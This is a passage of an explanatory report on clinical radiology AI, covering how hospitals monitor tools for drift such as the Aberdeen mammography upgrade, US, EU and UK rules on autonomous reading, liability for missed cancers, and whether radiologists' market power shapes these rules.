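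Tracking how often the software and radiologists disagree comes closer to measuring accuracy. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement from five radiology societies, recommends comparing the software's output with the radiologist's final report, because nobody can measure sensitivity in real time. The comparison can't reveal a cancer that both missed, and it is less useful if the radiologist saw the output before writing the report. If radiologists come to reject fewer of a tool's findings, as they did with the blood-clot software described earlier, the tool will appear to improve on a monitoring dashboard even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

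A hospital could find out whether the tool or the radiologists changed by having radiologists read a random sample of scans without seeing the tool's output. If they disagree with the tool as often as before on those scans, but less often on scans where they see its output, they have started deferring to it. Whether they are right to defer depends on the outcomes. When a tool reads scans alone, the hospital can count disagreements only if radiologists check a random sample, as *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests.

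### A machine upgrade in Aberdeen

In a well-documented case of drift, the X-ray machines changed while the AI stayed the same. Four of Aberdeen's mammography units received a software upgrade, on different dates between 2016 and 2019. When researchers later ran the AI tool, Mia, on the stored images, its recall rate jumped on each unit at the date of the upgrade. Before the upgrades, Mia would have recalled between 8% and 13% of women a month, and afterwards between 24% and 39%. The first human reader's rate stayed within a few points of 5%, so a sudden change in the women being screened was an unlikely cause. According to *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, the upgrade changed the sharpness of the images in a way that people could hardly see.

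The company set a threshold of 0.27 for the old version and 0.43 for the new one. The upgraded machines had imaged so few cancers that the researchers had to supply 35 more to make the second threshold reliable. With these thresholds, Mia would have recalled 13% of women and flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found.

The researchers could check that second figure because they already knew the outcomes. A hospital using the tool live could only raise the threshold until the recall rate looked normal, and it would not know whether sensitivity had recovered. During GEMINI, de Vries and colleagues avoided the problem by pausing all changes to the machines, but no hospital can do that for years.

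A new machine can cause a smaller shift in the recall rate. In the older British data, Kelly and colleagues found that Google's software recalled 6.3% of women on one Hologic model and 10.9% on its successor. About 600 examinations on each model would be enough to notice the difference. But a service that replaced one machine in ten and looked only at its overall rate would see a rise from 6.3% to less than 7%.

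### Children and other small groups

Many X-ray tools are meant only for adults. If someone changes the name of an examination or the rule that routes it, children's scans may start going to such a tool. The growth plates in a child's bones show up as dark lines, which software trained on adults might mark as fractures. Few of these cases would show in the hospital's overall figures. A daily count of scans from patients outside the permitted ages would reveal the error within a day, because the count should be zero. The British guidance has an appendix on the misdiagnosis of children by AI used outside its intended purpose.

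A scan can also fail to reach the software. Comparing the number of examinations taken with the number scored would have exposed the Aberdeen fault that kept 4,992 women's images out of GEMINI.

Under both the American and British guidance, hospitals should watch for differences between groups of patients, but missed cancers are too rare for one hospital to compare between groups. Even in a study of 115,973 women, Kelly and colleagues could not determine whether the software was as sensitive as the first reader for the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity. The result was compatible with anything from no difference to a sensitivity 16 percentage points lower for the software. A hospital can compare false alarms between groups much sooner, which is useful but gives little information about missed cancers.

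### Pooling results

Hospitals using the same product could combine their figures. Norway's programme screens about 250,000 women a year, so it would collect 86,000 examinations in about four months. Combining figures works best for detecting a fault that affects every site, such as a bad update. If one site in 20 began missing half its cancers, the combined detection rate would fall by only 2.5%, so a registry also has to compare sites with each other.

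The American College of Radiology's registry, Assess-AI, does this for several tools. Software at each hospital removes patients' identities and sends the registry the AI's results, details of the scan and the radiologist's report. A language model then reads the report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist found bleeding in the brain. The college's *Assess-AI FAQs* call the answer "surrogate ground truth", because no radiologist has checked it and the model can make mistakes. The registry calculates how often the AI and the report agree, and compares the hospital with similar ones. Hospital staff can look up the disagreements in their own records.

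Assess-AI could not detect the fall from 6 to 5 cancers per 1,000. The uses that the American College of Radiology (ACR) listed for it in 2026 include collapsed lungs and breast density, but not breast cancer detection. The registry also relies on radiologists' reports, which leave out whatever the radiologists miss. The ACR plans to connect it to patients' records, which would help. Early uptake was modest. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported four health systems fully live and dozens more preparing to join.

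### Switching the tool off

The American guideline tells hospitals to decide who can take a tool offline and to write stop rules. The only specific triggers in the council text concern children, such as repeated misrouting or a sustained high rate of overrides. A breast screening service would have to write its own triggers. For example, if the flag rate on any machine stayed outside its normal range for two weeks, radiologists would return to double reading that machine's images until a physicist found the cause. Someone on duty needs the authority to order this change, because a committee may not meet for weeks.

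The American College of Radiology recommends that hospitals respond to a fault by telling the company, auditing a sample of cases and, if patients are at risk, suspending the tool or going back to the earlier version. The hospital then monitors the repaired tool for a while before restoring it fully. British hospitals should also report harm and near misses to the medicines regulator, whether or not the company does. Switching the tool off protects only future patients, so the hospital must also decide which earlier scans to reread.

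Switching the tool off also requires enough radiologists to work without it. A service that screens 20,000 women a year and has a second reader only for the top tenth of scores does 22,000 reads, instead of the 40,000 it would do if every examination were read twice. Switching off adds about 360 reads a week, which take about 7 hours at 50 examinations an hour, the pace the MASAI researchers assumed, or 12 hours at the slower Swedish rate of 29 an hour. A programme that has used AI to cut its staff may no longer have enough radiologists to switch it off. Vara's monitoring system, which can return a site to full radiologist reading, also depends on the site having spare radiologist time.

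### Who pays

In Europe, manufacturers have the main legal duty to monitor their products, according to *Post Market Surveillance for AI in Medical Imaging*, but hospitals do much of the daily work. Registry fees are a small part of the cost. Assess-AI, an ACR registry, charges $1,500 for a practice with up to five radiologists and five locations, and $12,500 for the largest practices, plus $500 to register. AHRA, the association of American imaging managers, points out that hospitals already in other ACR registries have much of the necessary software.

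Staff time is harder to find. Someone has to connect the systems, investigate alerts and retest the tool after each update. The Mayo Clinic has had a dedicated team since 2019 for the algorithms it builds itself, 17 of which are in clinical use. But in *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) found few published accounts of how to monitor such tools in practice. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, hospitals elsewhere often rely on informal complaints, occasional audits and incident reports.

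A small practice has to do about as much work on each tool as a large one, but learns less from that work. A clinic that reads 5,000 mammograms a year would need about 17 years to collect 86,000. The ACR's guideline allows practices to share staff or use regional services. The ACR has also asked the Food and Drug Administration to let manufacturers meet some of their monitoring duties by taking part in registries like its own. That could give companies a reason to help pay, though the ACR would also benefit because it owns such a registry.

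Pressure on small practices may grow, because the ACR is developing formal accreditation for imaging AI. AuntMinnie's *SIIM* reports that the ACR's council may approve it in spring 2027. A practice without a data scientist can still check every week that the software scored every eligible scan, that the patients were the right age, that no machine or software version has changed, and that the flag rate on each machine is normal. These checks would have caught the Aberdeen upgrade, but a small practice can detect a slow loss of sensitivity only by pooling its results with those of other practices.

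## What regulators require and who answers for errors

Hospitals may depart from professional guidelines on testing and monitoring, but they must follow the law. A device regulator decides whether a company may sell an AI tool. Permission to sell it doesn't settle whether a hospital may use it without a human reader, which depends on rules covering screening, hospitals and medical licences. Nor does it settle who pays if a patient is harmed, which a court may have to decide.

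### Permission to sell in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes, according to the controls needed to make them reasonably safe and effective. The common types of radiology AI are in class II, the middle one. Before selling such a device, a company normally has to notify the FDA and show that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale (Federal Register, 2025). This is called 510(k) clearance, after the section of the law that requires it. The new device must have the same intended use as the old one, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety. The company doesn't have to show that patients live longer or that fewer cancers are missed, so a tool can be cleared without a trial like MASAI.

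A device's intended use is what its manufacturer says it is for. For these tools, manufacturers assume that a physician reads the image. MammoScreen 4, a mammography tool, is meant to assist interpreting physicians, and its description includes a warning against basing patient decisions solely on its analysis, according to the regulatory consultancy Innolitics. The FDA's class for software that marks findings covers tools designed to work with physicians rather than replace them, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*.

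Software that issued results on its own would have a different intended use, so a company couldn't get it cleared by comparing it with these tools. The company would have to ask the FDA to create a new type of device with its own controls, as the maker of the eye-disease software IDx-DR did in 2018. Later companies could then claim equivalence to the first autonomous tool, so the first application would matter far more than later ones.

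Physicians may generally use a cleared device for purposes its maker never claimed, because the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. A hospital that used a device without a physician would struggle to rely on that freedom. In February 2026 comments to the FDA, the American College of Radiology complained that vague descriptions of who should use a tool already lead to uses that go beyond the practice of medicine.

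### Who may interpret a scan

Federal law is strictest about mammograms. The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 requires a qualified physician to interpret them, and *Quality standards*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), applies the qualifications to "all physicians interpreting mammograms". The eCFR definitions require an interpreting physician to hold a medical licence. The report must name that physician. The clinic must also calculate each physician's recall rate, cancer detection rate and positive predictive value (the share of suspicious readings that turn out to be cancer) every year, as the FDA explains. If software alone cleared a mammogram, there would be no physician to name in the report, and the reading would not count in any physician's annual figures.

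Some radiologists could also lose their qualification because of autonomous reading, since they must read at least 960 mammograms every two years to keep it. If software cleared 70% of a clinic's mammograms, a radiologist who now reads 3,000 in two years would read 900.

X-rays have no equivalent federal law. *42 CFR 482.26*, as reproduced by North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS), requires hospitals that take part in Medicare to have a radiologist supervise their X-ray services. But the radiologist has to interpret only the tests that the hospital's medical staff think need a radiologist's specialised knowledge. Whoever interprets a test must sign the interpretation, and this presupposes that a practitioner has made one. An emergency doctor could therefore read an X-ray with AI and sign the report without involving a radiologist.

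State law also restricts who may interpret an X-ray. New York State Education Department's *Article 131* defines medicine to include "diagnosing" any human disease, and only a licensed or otherwise authorised person may practise it. The definition doesn't mention radiologists, so any licensed physician can read an X-ray. Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 3515* bars radiology specialists' assistants from giving any diagnostic interpretation of an image. A hospital would have trouble arguing that software may call an X-ray normal when a trained assistant may not.

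One could argue that the software's result is like a blood test. A laboratory machine's count goes to the doctor who ordered it without another physician interpreting it first, and that doctor makes the diagnosis. This is reasonable for an X-ray ordered by an emergency doctor who will examine the patient anyway. It works less well for a screening mammogram, where a healthy woman gets a letter saying that the result is normal and may not see a doctor at all.

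Mitchell Katz, the New York hospital chief, asked his colleagues about changing the state's rules, but his plan would also need several changes to federal rules.

| Requirement | Scans affected | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A tool authorised for use without a reader | Mammograms and X-rays | The FDA, once a company applies |
| Interpretation by a qualified physician | Mammograms | Congress |
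| A signed interpretation | Hospital X-rays | The federal agency that runs Medicare |
| Diagnosis only by a licensed or authorised person | Mammograms and X-rays | New York's legislature |

The simplest change in New York would be an exception to the licensing law that lets hospitals issue normal results from authorised software and names who is responsible for them. The state would also have to decide whether Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, should pay for these results. Its current payment rule recognises radiologists, other physicians, dentists and podiatrists as qualified practitioners, according to Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*. States could instead restrict this use of software, and the ACR has drafted a model law for them.

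### Harrison.ai's petition

Companies have tried to loosen the US rules on selling these tools, but not the rules on who reads the scan. In January 2021, the FDA proposed ending 510(k) review for broad groups of products, including much AI software, but the Biden administration dropped the plan, according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*. On 22 October 2025, the Australian radiology company Harrison.ai asked for a narrower exemption, arguing that manufacturers cut down their products for the US market and seek clearance for only a few narrow tasks, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*.

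Under the petition, a manufacturer with one clearance for detection or diagnosis software could have sold other products of those types without a new review. For example, a company with a cleared fracture detector could have launched a breast cancer detector. To sell a triage tool without a new review, a company would have needed an earlier clearance for triage. The company would have had to monitor each product after launch and supply it only to sites that trained their users, and the existing technical requirements would still have applied. The law treats a petition of this kind as granted if the FDA does not respond within 180 days.

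The ACR set out conditions in case the FDA granted the petition, without supporting or opposing it outright. It wanted an earlier clearance to count only for similar technology, so that clearance of a chest X-ray tool would not count for a chest CT tool. It also asked for public summaries of each product's performance, random audits, and compulsory participation in a national registry such as its own Assess-AI. Its members worried that the exemption would shift the work of checking tools onto hospitals, which would not be paid for it, and that small practices would have to rely on manufacturers' claims.

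One of the ACR's conditions, which the petition had also proposed, was that every main user be a "qualified end user", trained to interpret the images without the device. This would have kept a human reader for every exempted product, whatever state law allowed.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the exemption. It argued that a company's success with one product does not show that its next one will work, because the patients, the images and the ways the software can fail differ. RSNA agreed that the present system is too rigid for software that needs updating. It favoured compulsory "predetermined change control plans", in which the FDA approves specified future updates in advance, and wanted hospitals as well as companies to report problems.

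The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026, about three weeks before the deadline. Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed it, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency reasoned that clearance of one device doesn't establish that the company's methods would suit a different one. A tool that finds suspicious spots needs different tests from one that grades a spot the radiologist has already chosen. The petition would also have let companies judge the risk of their own products and design monitoring to match, with no way for the FDA to assess each plan.

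One of the FDA's usual grounds for exempting a device is that users can readily detect harmful changes in it. Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists would notice such changes by looking at the images. The FDA replied that radiologists often can't know at the time whether the software is right, since telling a true alarm from a false one may take a biopsy. Monitoring the software by counting cancers is also slow, which supports the FDA on this point.

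Over several years, the FDA put every application under one product code on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of these companies already had a clearance for similar software. The FDA cited this as evidence that earlier clearance is a poor sign of competence. Harrison.ai cited the same statistic in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* and concluded that the evidence requirements themselves should be reconsidered. Judging between these views requires the details of the holds. If companies had to fix weak products, the review was useful, but if they only had to rerun a sound test in a different format, it mostly caused delay.

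Companies still get radiology AI through review, and the FDA cleared at least 255 such devices in 2025. But that count doesn't show whether the cleared versions do less than those sold elsewhere, as Harrison.ai complains. The company points out that the FDA doesn't track how often manufacturers drop findings from a product during review.

### Do qualified users make reader studies unnecessary?

Companies selling detection or diagnosis tools often have to show in a reader study that people interpret images better with the tool. The ACR also suggested that these studies may matter less if every user can already read the images unaided, and that the FDA could then rely on standalone performance (the tool's accuracy on its own). Harrison.ai supports the same change because reader studies are expensive and, in its view, clinicians routinely verify AI output.

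Reading an image unaided is a different skill from knowing when to reject software's advice. On average, the 227 radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gained nothing from software that was more accurate than most of them. The software's accuracy on its own would be a better guide if nobody read the scan afterwards. The ACR wants the tools to support expert judgement instead of replacing it, and for that use the FDA needs to know how experts perform with them.

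Harrison.ai has a stronger case when a tool covers a hundred findings, because a separate reader study for each would be impractical and would include very few cases of the rarest findings. The FDA could require standalone results for every finding, and reader studies only for those where a mistake is especially dangerous or easy to overlook. Under that approach, a change in how the tool displays its advice would justify a new reader study even if the algorithm stayed the same.

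### Tools that draft reports

In the United States, no company is yet allowed to sell a tool that drafts a radiology report from the image. Several companies have a "breakthrough device designation" for such tools. The FDA gives this designation to devices that might improve the diagnosis or treatment of serious conditions, and the company gets more frequent contact with the agency and priority in review. The designation is not approval, and the company still has to prove that the device is safe and effective.

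Cognita's chest X-ray tool had received the FDA's breakthrough device designation by March 2026, reportedly the first for generative AI in radiology (Hall, 2026). Aidoc (2026) announced the same designation for its First Read tool in June. First Read should eventually draft text on more than 100 findings, but the designation covers only four life-threatening ones. An Aidoc spokesperson told MedTech Dive that a radiologist must sign every report.

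Harrison.ai followed in November, announcing its designation in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology* (2026). In a pilot study, its drafts cut reporting time by 49%, compared with the 15.5% that Northwestern measured in ordinary work. The announcement also states that only 16% of breakthrough devices have ever received marketing authorisation. Many of the others are still in development, so this is not a failure rate, but it does mean that a hospital can infer little from the designation.

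Palmer (2026) reported in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* that radiology practices were already using these tools on patients' X-rays in studies approved by ethics boards, and that Hartford HealthCare planned to try First Read in emergency departments and intensive care. The duty to notify the FDA applies to commercial distribution, which may explain how Northwestern could use its own drafting model before any company could sell one.

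The FDA has not yet explained how it will regulate generative AI, and testing a tool that can report so many things is difficult. If a tool checks for 100 findings and wrongly reports each in 1% of healthy people, 63% of healthy people would get at least one false finding in their draft report, assuming the mistakes are independent. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% would lower that to about 10%. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten such models, told Palmer that the models are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely, and can still report findings that aren't there.

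Regulators have an easier task when the software only marks what it finds. In September 2026, DeepHealth got 510(k) clearance for a tool that detects and locates suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The tool runs on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, so using one does not by itself prevent clearance.

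### Certificates and national rules in Europe

In the European Union, a notified body usually reviews such a tool instead of the regulator. Notified bodies are organisations that national governments designate to assess devices, and the manufacturer pays for the review. The notified body examines the technical documents, the clinical evidence and the company's quality system, and issues a certificate. The company can then put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU for the purpose the certificate covers. Vara's certificate covers autonomous reading, a use for which no American mammography tool has clearance.

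The certificate doesn't override national rules on how images are read, such as Germany's. The EU's Medical Device Regulation leaves the organisation of health services to national law, so a country can require two radiologists to read every mammogram, whatever devices are on sale. European radiation law makes a practitioner clinically responsible for each medical exposure, including evaluating the result. Each country has put that duty into its own rules, so a screening programme would have to check whether its country's rules let software evaluate the result.

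The EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment, which it classes as high-risk. Manufacturers will have to design these devices so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Hospitals will have to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The EU has postponed these duties for medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

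Oversight need not mean that a human reads every scan. When AI is used to identify people remotely from their faces or other features, the Act requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it. It has no such requirement for medical images. A company could therefore argue that it provides enough oversight by monitoring a site and returning it to full radiologist reading when something goes wrong. A critic could answer that nobody can override an incorrect "normal" result without seeing the image. No court has ruled on this, and the answer may depend on how quickly the monitoring can detect a fault.

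### Who may evaluate an X-ray in Britain

British law ties the reading of X-rays less closely to job titles than American mammography law does. Under the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017, the employer must make sure that someone evaluates each X-ray and records the result. That person must be a trained "operator" whom the employer has authorised for the task. The operator can be a radiologist, a radiographer trained in reporting or another suitable professional, which allowed radiographers to report many of the X-rays in LungIMPACT.

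An operator has to be a person, so software can't be one. It can help someone evaluate an X-ray, but under the usual reading of the regulations it can't do the evaluation alone. Autonomous reporting would therefore need either a change in the regulations or an accepted arrangement in which a named person takes responsibility for results they haven't individually checked. Such an arrangement would greatly stretch the meaning of "evaluate".

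### Who is liable for a missed cancer

Patients harmed by a missed diagnosis usually sue for negligence. They have to show that the defendant owed them a duty, fell below a reasonable standard of care and harmed them as a result. The court compares a radiologist with a competent colleague, so missing a cancer is not automatically negligent. Causation can be harder to prove, because a woman whose tumour was visible two years earlier may also have to show that earlier treatment would have given her a better outcome.

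A radiologist who follows an AI tool's wrong "normal" tag cannot simply blame the software, because the manufacturer instructs physicians to use their own judgement. A radiologist who dismisses a correct warning will have to explain why. If most radiologists come to use such tools, doing so could become part of the standard of care, and a patient might argue that reading without one was negligent.

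A hospital is generally responsible for its employees' negligence. It can also be negligent itself, for example by buying a tool without testing it, sending children's scans to software meant for adults, or leaving a threshold unchanged after a machine upgrade like Aberdeen's. A written monitoring plan helps the hospital defend itself if staff followed it, but it would support the patient's case if they ignored an alarm for two months.

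The vendor can be liable for a defective product or inadequate warnings. As long as a physician reads every scan, the vendor can argue that the physician had the last chance to catch the mistake. FDA clearance gives the vendor limited protection. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed patients to bring state-law claims over a device cleared through the FDA's 510(k) process, largely because 510(k) review focuses more on equivalence than on safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked many such claims over devices that had passed the FDA's stricter premarket approval.

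From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules explicitly cover software. A patient suing over a product sold after that date will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court can presume that the software was defective.

Autonomous reading removes the radiologist, an obvious person to sue, so the patient would have to sue the hospital that chose the software and the company that made it. Neither could argue that a physician should have caught the mistake. Hospitals and vendors can divide the cost by contract, but they can't sign away the patient's right to sue. Before it stops using a human reader, a hospital should have the vendor's share of liability in writing, backed by enough insurance to cover a fault that affects hundreds of women.

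### How jurors judge a radiologist who overrules AI

Few cases about radiology AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have studied mock jurors instead. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 American adults a short account of a lawsuit in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer and the patient had suffered serious harm. They randomly varied what they told participants about AI. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

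| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it, but the radiologist did not | 73% | 79% |

Overruling a correct AI lowered support for the radiologist by about one participant in six or seven, compared with using no AI. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong did not clearly raise support, since those differences could be due to chance. The tool therefore added more legal risk than protection for the radiologist.

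In the brain-bleed case where the AI had also missed the abnormality, telling people that only 1% of the AI's normal results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from 50% to 34%. A radiologist's lawyer would therefore want the jury to hear the tool's error rates. But a rate like this can be low simply because the disease is rare, so this evidence could also mislead a jury.

Each participant read a few paragraphs alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, see the images and argue with one another, so the percentages don't predict how often patients would win. The comparison between the groups is more reliable, because each participant read a randomly assigned version.

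In a later experiment, Bernstein and other researchers varied whether the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's correct warning. About three-quarters of mock jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the warning already showing. About half did when the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it. Reading first without AI had little effect on accuracy in the experiments described earlier, so the practice may protect radiologists in court more than it helps patients.

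Fear of blame could lead radiologists to accept more of the software's alarms, because a jury sees the rare case in which a radiologist dismissed a real cancer but not the many in which the same radiologist spared a woman a needless biopsy. In MASAI, radiologists did not recall at least 2,690 of the 3,800 women with the top score. If they had recalled a tenth of those 2,690 to protect themselves, they would have added about 270 recalls, nearly all of healthy women, and raised false alarms by about a third.

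Records of disagreement make the problem worse. A log of overrides helps a hospital find faults, but it also lists the times a radiologist rejected an AI reading that might have been right. New York's *Article 131* protects quality-assurance review records from disclosure in lawsuits, with some exceptions. A note in the patient's own file may not have that protection, so a hospital should get legal advice on where to keep the log before asking radiologists to fill it in honestly.

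## Whether radiologists' market power decides how AI is used

Many of the laws and guidelines on AI reading require a physician to interpret the scan. Radiologists' organisations wrote some of the guidelines and lobby on the laws, and radiologists earn their living by interpreting scans. Critics suspect that the rules protect radiologists' incomes as well as patients.

Their argument rests on market power, the ability of a group of sellers to get better prices or terms than competition would allow. Only licensed practitioners may interpret scans, and a radiologist takes many years to train, so hospitals can't quickly find more. If a radiologist must also read every scan that software reads, the software can never compete with radiologists. Suppose a radiologist charges $10 to read an X-ray and software costs $1. A hospital free to choose would pay $1 for each X-ray the software reads well.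 A hospital that has to use both pays $11, however good the software becomes. Patients face higher bills and longer waits, and radiologists can defend the rule as a safety measure.

Radiologists' enthusiasm for assistive AI is consistent with the claim that their market power decides how AI is used. They gain from any tool that lets them sign more reports in an hour, and lose only when their signature becomes unnecessary.

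Radiologists' influence on the rules is fairly easy to show, but regulators, insurers and hospitals have their own reasons for wanting a human reader, so it is much harder to show that the rules would be different without that influence.

### How radiologists can keep the work

The American College of Radiology (ACR) opposes letting anyone but physicians interpret scans. In May 2026 it backed a Senate bill on radiologist assistants, who are radiographers with extra training, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Announces Support for Medicare Access to Radiology Care Act* (2026). Medicare would pay the radiologist for the assistants' work, and the assistants could not interpret scans or practise independently. The bill would let a radiologist serve more patients without creating competitors who read scans. The college's *ACR 2025 impact report* also describes a fund to fight "scope creep",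 the spread of other professions into physicians' work. The fund awarded $95,000 in 2025, which is small by the standards of American lobbying.

The American College of Radiology's *Model Legislative Language* (2024), a draft for state legislatures, applies the same principle to AI. Only a "qualified end-user" could use an imaging AI device. The term means a licensed physician who can interpret the images without the device and is trained to judge its output. That physician would have to review the output before anyone decided on the patient's care, and could overrule it without pressure from the hospital. An alternative version extends the rule to AI devices throughout medicine.

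The rule has a plausible safety purpose, because someone who can't read an X-ray will struggle to tell when the software is wrong. But it would exclude some of the people who need help most, such as a nurse in a rural clinic who wants to use a fracture detector when no physician is available to read the X-ray. Read strictly, the rule could also delay the response to urgent warnings. At Northwestern, software flagged collapsed lungs well before radiologists phoned about them. Under the rule, a doctor who wasn't qualified to read the X-ray couldn't act on the flag until a qualified person had read it.

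The model law has had little visible success. Oklahoma's House Bill 1915 uses its main terms, including "qualified end-user", but Legilist's *HB 1915* (2025) lists no action since legislators sent the bill to the Rules Committee in February 2025. A Rhode Island bill would have required coverage of AI analysis of breast images if a qualified physician independently reviewed and approved the result, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Highlights Healthcare-Related Artificial Intelligence Bills*. Delaware's House Bill 191 would bar AI from holding a licence in certain health professions. The American College of Radiology (2026) was tracking that bill in April, though not necessarily supporting it. Radiologists may not need new laws, since federal law already requires a physician to interpret mammograms and state licensing laws restrict who may diagnose disease.

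A profession can also raise its pay by training too few people. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, in Works in Progress, reports that American programmes offered a record 1,208 diagnostic radiology training positions in 2025, 4% more than the year before. The additional trainees, about 46 of them, will take five or six years to qualify. The increase is small, but a group determined to restrict its numbers would not want any increase. Radiologists also don't control the total, because Medicare pays for much of American residency training and Congress limits the number of places it funds.

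Radiologists' pay is high. Mousa puts their average income at $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, gives a later figure of $571,000, up 9% in a year. American consumer prices rose by roughly a third in the decade to 2025, so most of the 48% was inflation. The number of active radiologists grew by 10% over about ten years, while caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025 alone. In May 2026, employers had 7,469 open job postings, a fifth of them more than 60 days old. Pay would rise in these conditions even if radiologists had no power over the rules, so these figures are evidence of a shortage but don't establish who caused it.

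Payment rules give radiologists another way to protect their work. Committees of the American Medical Association create the billing codes for medical services and recommend how much each is worth, using evidence that specialty societies present. The American College of Radiology (ACR) presented more than 50 new or revised codes in 2025. The federal government makes the final decision on Medicare's fees. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read. A hospital that removed the radiologist would save the salary but lose the fee for reading, so hospitals also have a reason to keep a physician's signature on every report.

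Radiologists have been less successful at getting paid for using AI. Medicare once paid about $7 extra for a mammogram read with older computer-aided detection software, but stopped in 2018. Insurers generally don't pay for the newer tools. If radiologists could dictate payment, they would probably have kept the extra $7 and added to it.

Radiologists also have influence as customers. Isidro and Jha described radiologists as the main buyers of radiology AI in 2020, and recounted how companies stopped promising to replace them and began selling AI as a way to help them. Companies did this without a law requiring it, because they design products their customers will buy. But Isidro and Jha thought radiologists feared being slowed down by AI more than being replaced by it.

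That complaint has persisted. *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (Issue Number One, 2026) cites a 2024 ACR survey in which 70% of radiologists viewed AI tools positively, but only 46% said the tools' accuracy met their expectations. Langlotz told Imaging Technology News that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026). Consumers ordinarily reject products that waste their time. It would be better evidence of market power if radiologists refused tools that clearly saved time.

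### The 2020 letter to the FDA

The clearest case of radiologists opposing autonomous AI followed an FDA workshop in February 2020, where some speakers proposed ways to authorise software that would identify normal scans or rule out critical diseases on its own. The ACR and RSNA objected in a joint letter, reported by RAPS (2020), a professional society for regulatory specialists. They wrote that adequately safe autonomous software was "a long way off" and asked the FDA to wait until existing tools were more widely used and physicians had documented those tools' safety under supervision.

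The ACR and RSNA had good safety reasons for asking the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI, whatever their other motives. In *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, Ridley reports their argument that scanners and imaging methods varied too much between hospitals and that nobody had a reliable way to ensure that software kept working. Later evidence, including the Swiss comparison of mammography machines and the Aberdeen upgrade, supports both points. Mousa adds that among the radiology models in 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at a single hospital.

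The exception they made is more suspicious. They welcomed autonomous software that would look for undiagnosed chronic conditions, such as emphysema or osteoporosis, on scans taken for another purpose and send the results to the patient's care team. This software could also fail on an unfamiliar scanner, but it adds findings to scans that radiologists still read, so it takes no work away from them. In fairness, a mistake about bone density usually does less harm than a missed tumour.

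The societies' conditions would also be hard to meet. They reasonably wanted assurance that the software would be as safe and effective as the physicians it replaced. But supervised use can't fully show how software performs without supervision, because a radiologist who has seen the software's result may miss the same tumour the software missed. By 2024 the profession had become slightly more open to autonomous use. According to RSNA, a joint statement by several radiology societies suggested ways to assess whether a tool is suitable for it.

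In another dispute, radiologists opposed looser rules that didn't threaten their jobs. The American College of Radiology's *Radiology Societies Urge HHS to Reject Proposed Deregulation of Specific AI Software* (2021) describes a letter against exempting triage, detection and diagnosis software from 510(k) review. These tools assist physicians, and the exemption might have lowered their price. Fear of poor products therefore explains the opposition better than fear of replacement, though a sceptic could argue that strict review keeps out companies that might later build a replacement.

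The ACR promotes AI that radiologists supervise. On 1 December 2026 it launched an accreditation programme for facilities that use AI, which will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). The programme will examine how facilities choose, test and monitor their tools. It could improve safety, and it would also give the ACR more influence if insurers or states began to require accreditation.

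### Regulators' and insurers' own reasons

The FDA doesn't simply follow the profession's wishes. When it refused Harrison.ai's petition, it relied partly on its own records of problems in companies' applications. It had also authorised the autonomous eye-disease software IDx-DR, although eye doctors are paid for that work too. According to Mousa, the patient must be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and the software must reject poor images and refer the patient to a specialist. The FDA was therefore willing to remove the human reader for a narrow question when the company could show that the software would reject images it couldn't assess.

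According to Mousa, malpractice insurers are cautious about AI because a faulty algorithm could harm many patients at once. Standard contracts now often exclude "diagnoses generated autonomously by software", and one insurer sells a policy with an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Insurers have no obvious interest in preserving radiologists' jobs, and since they pay for radiologists' mistakes, they would have a reason to encourage autonomous software if they expected it to reduce claims.

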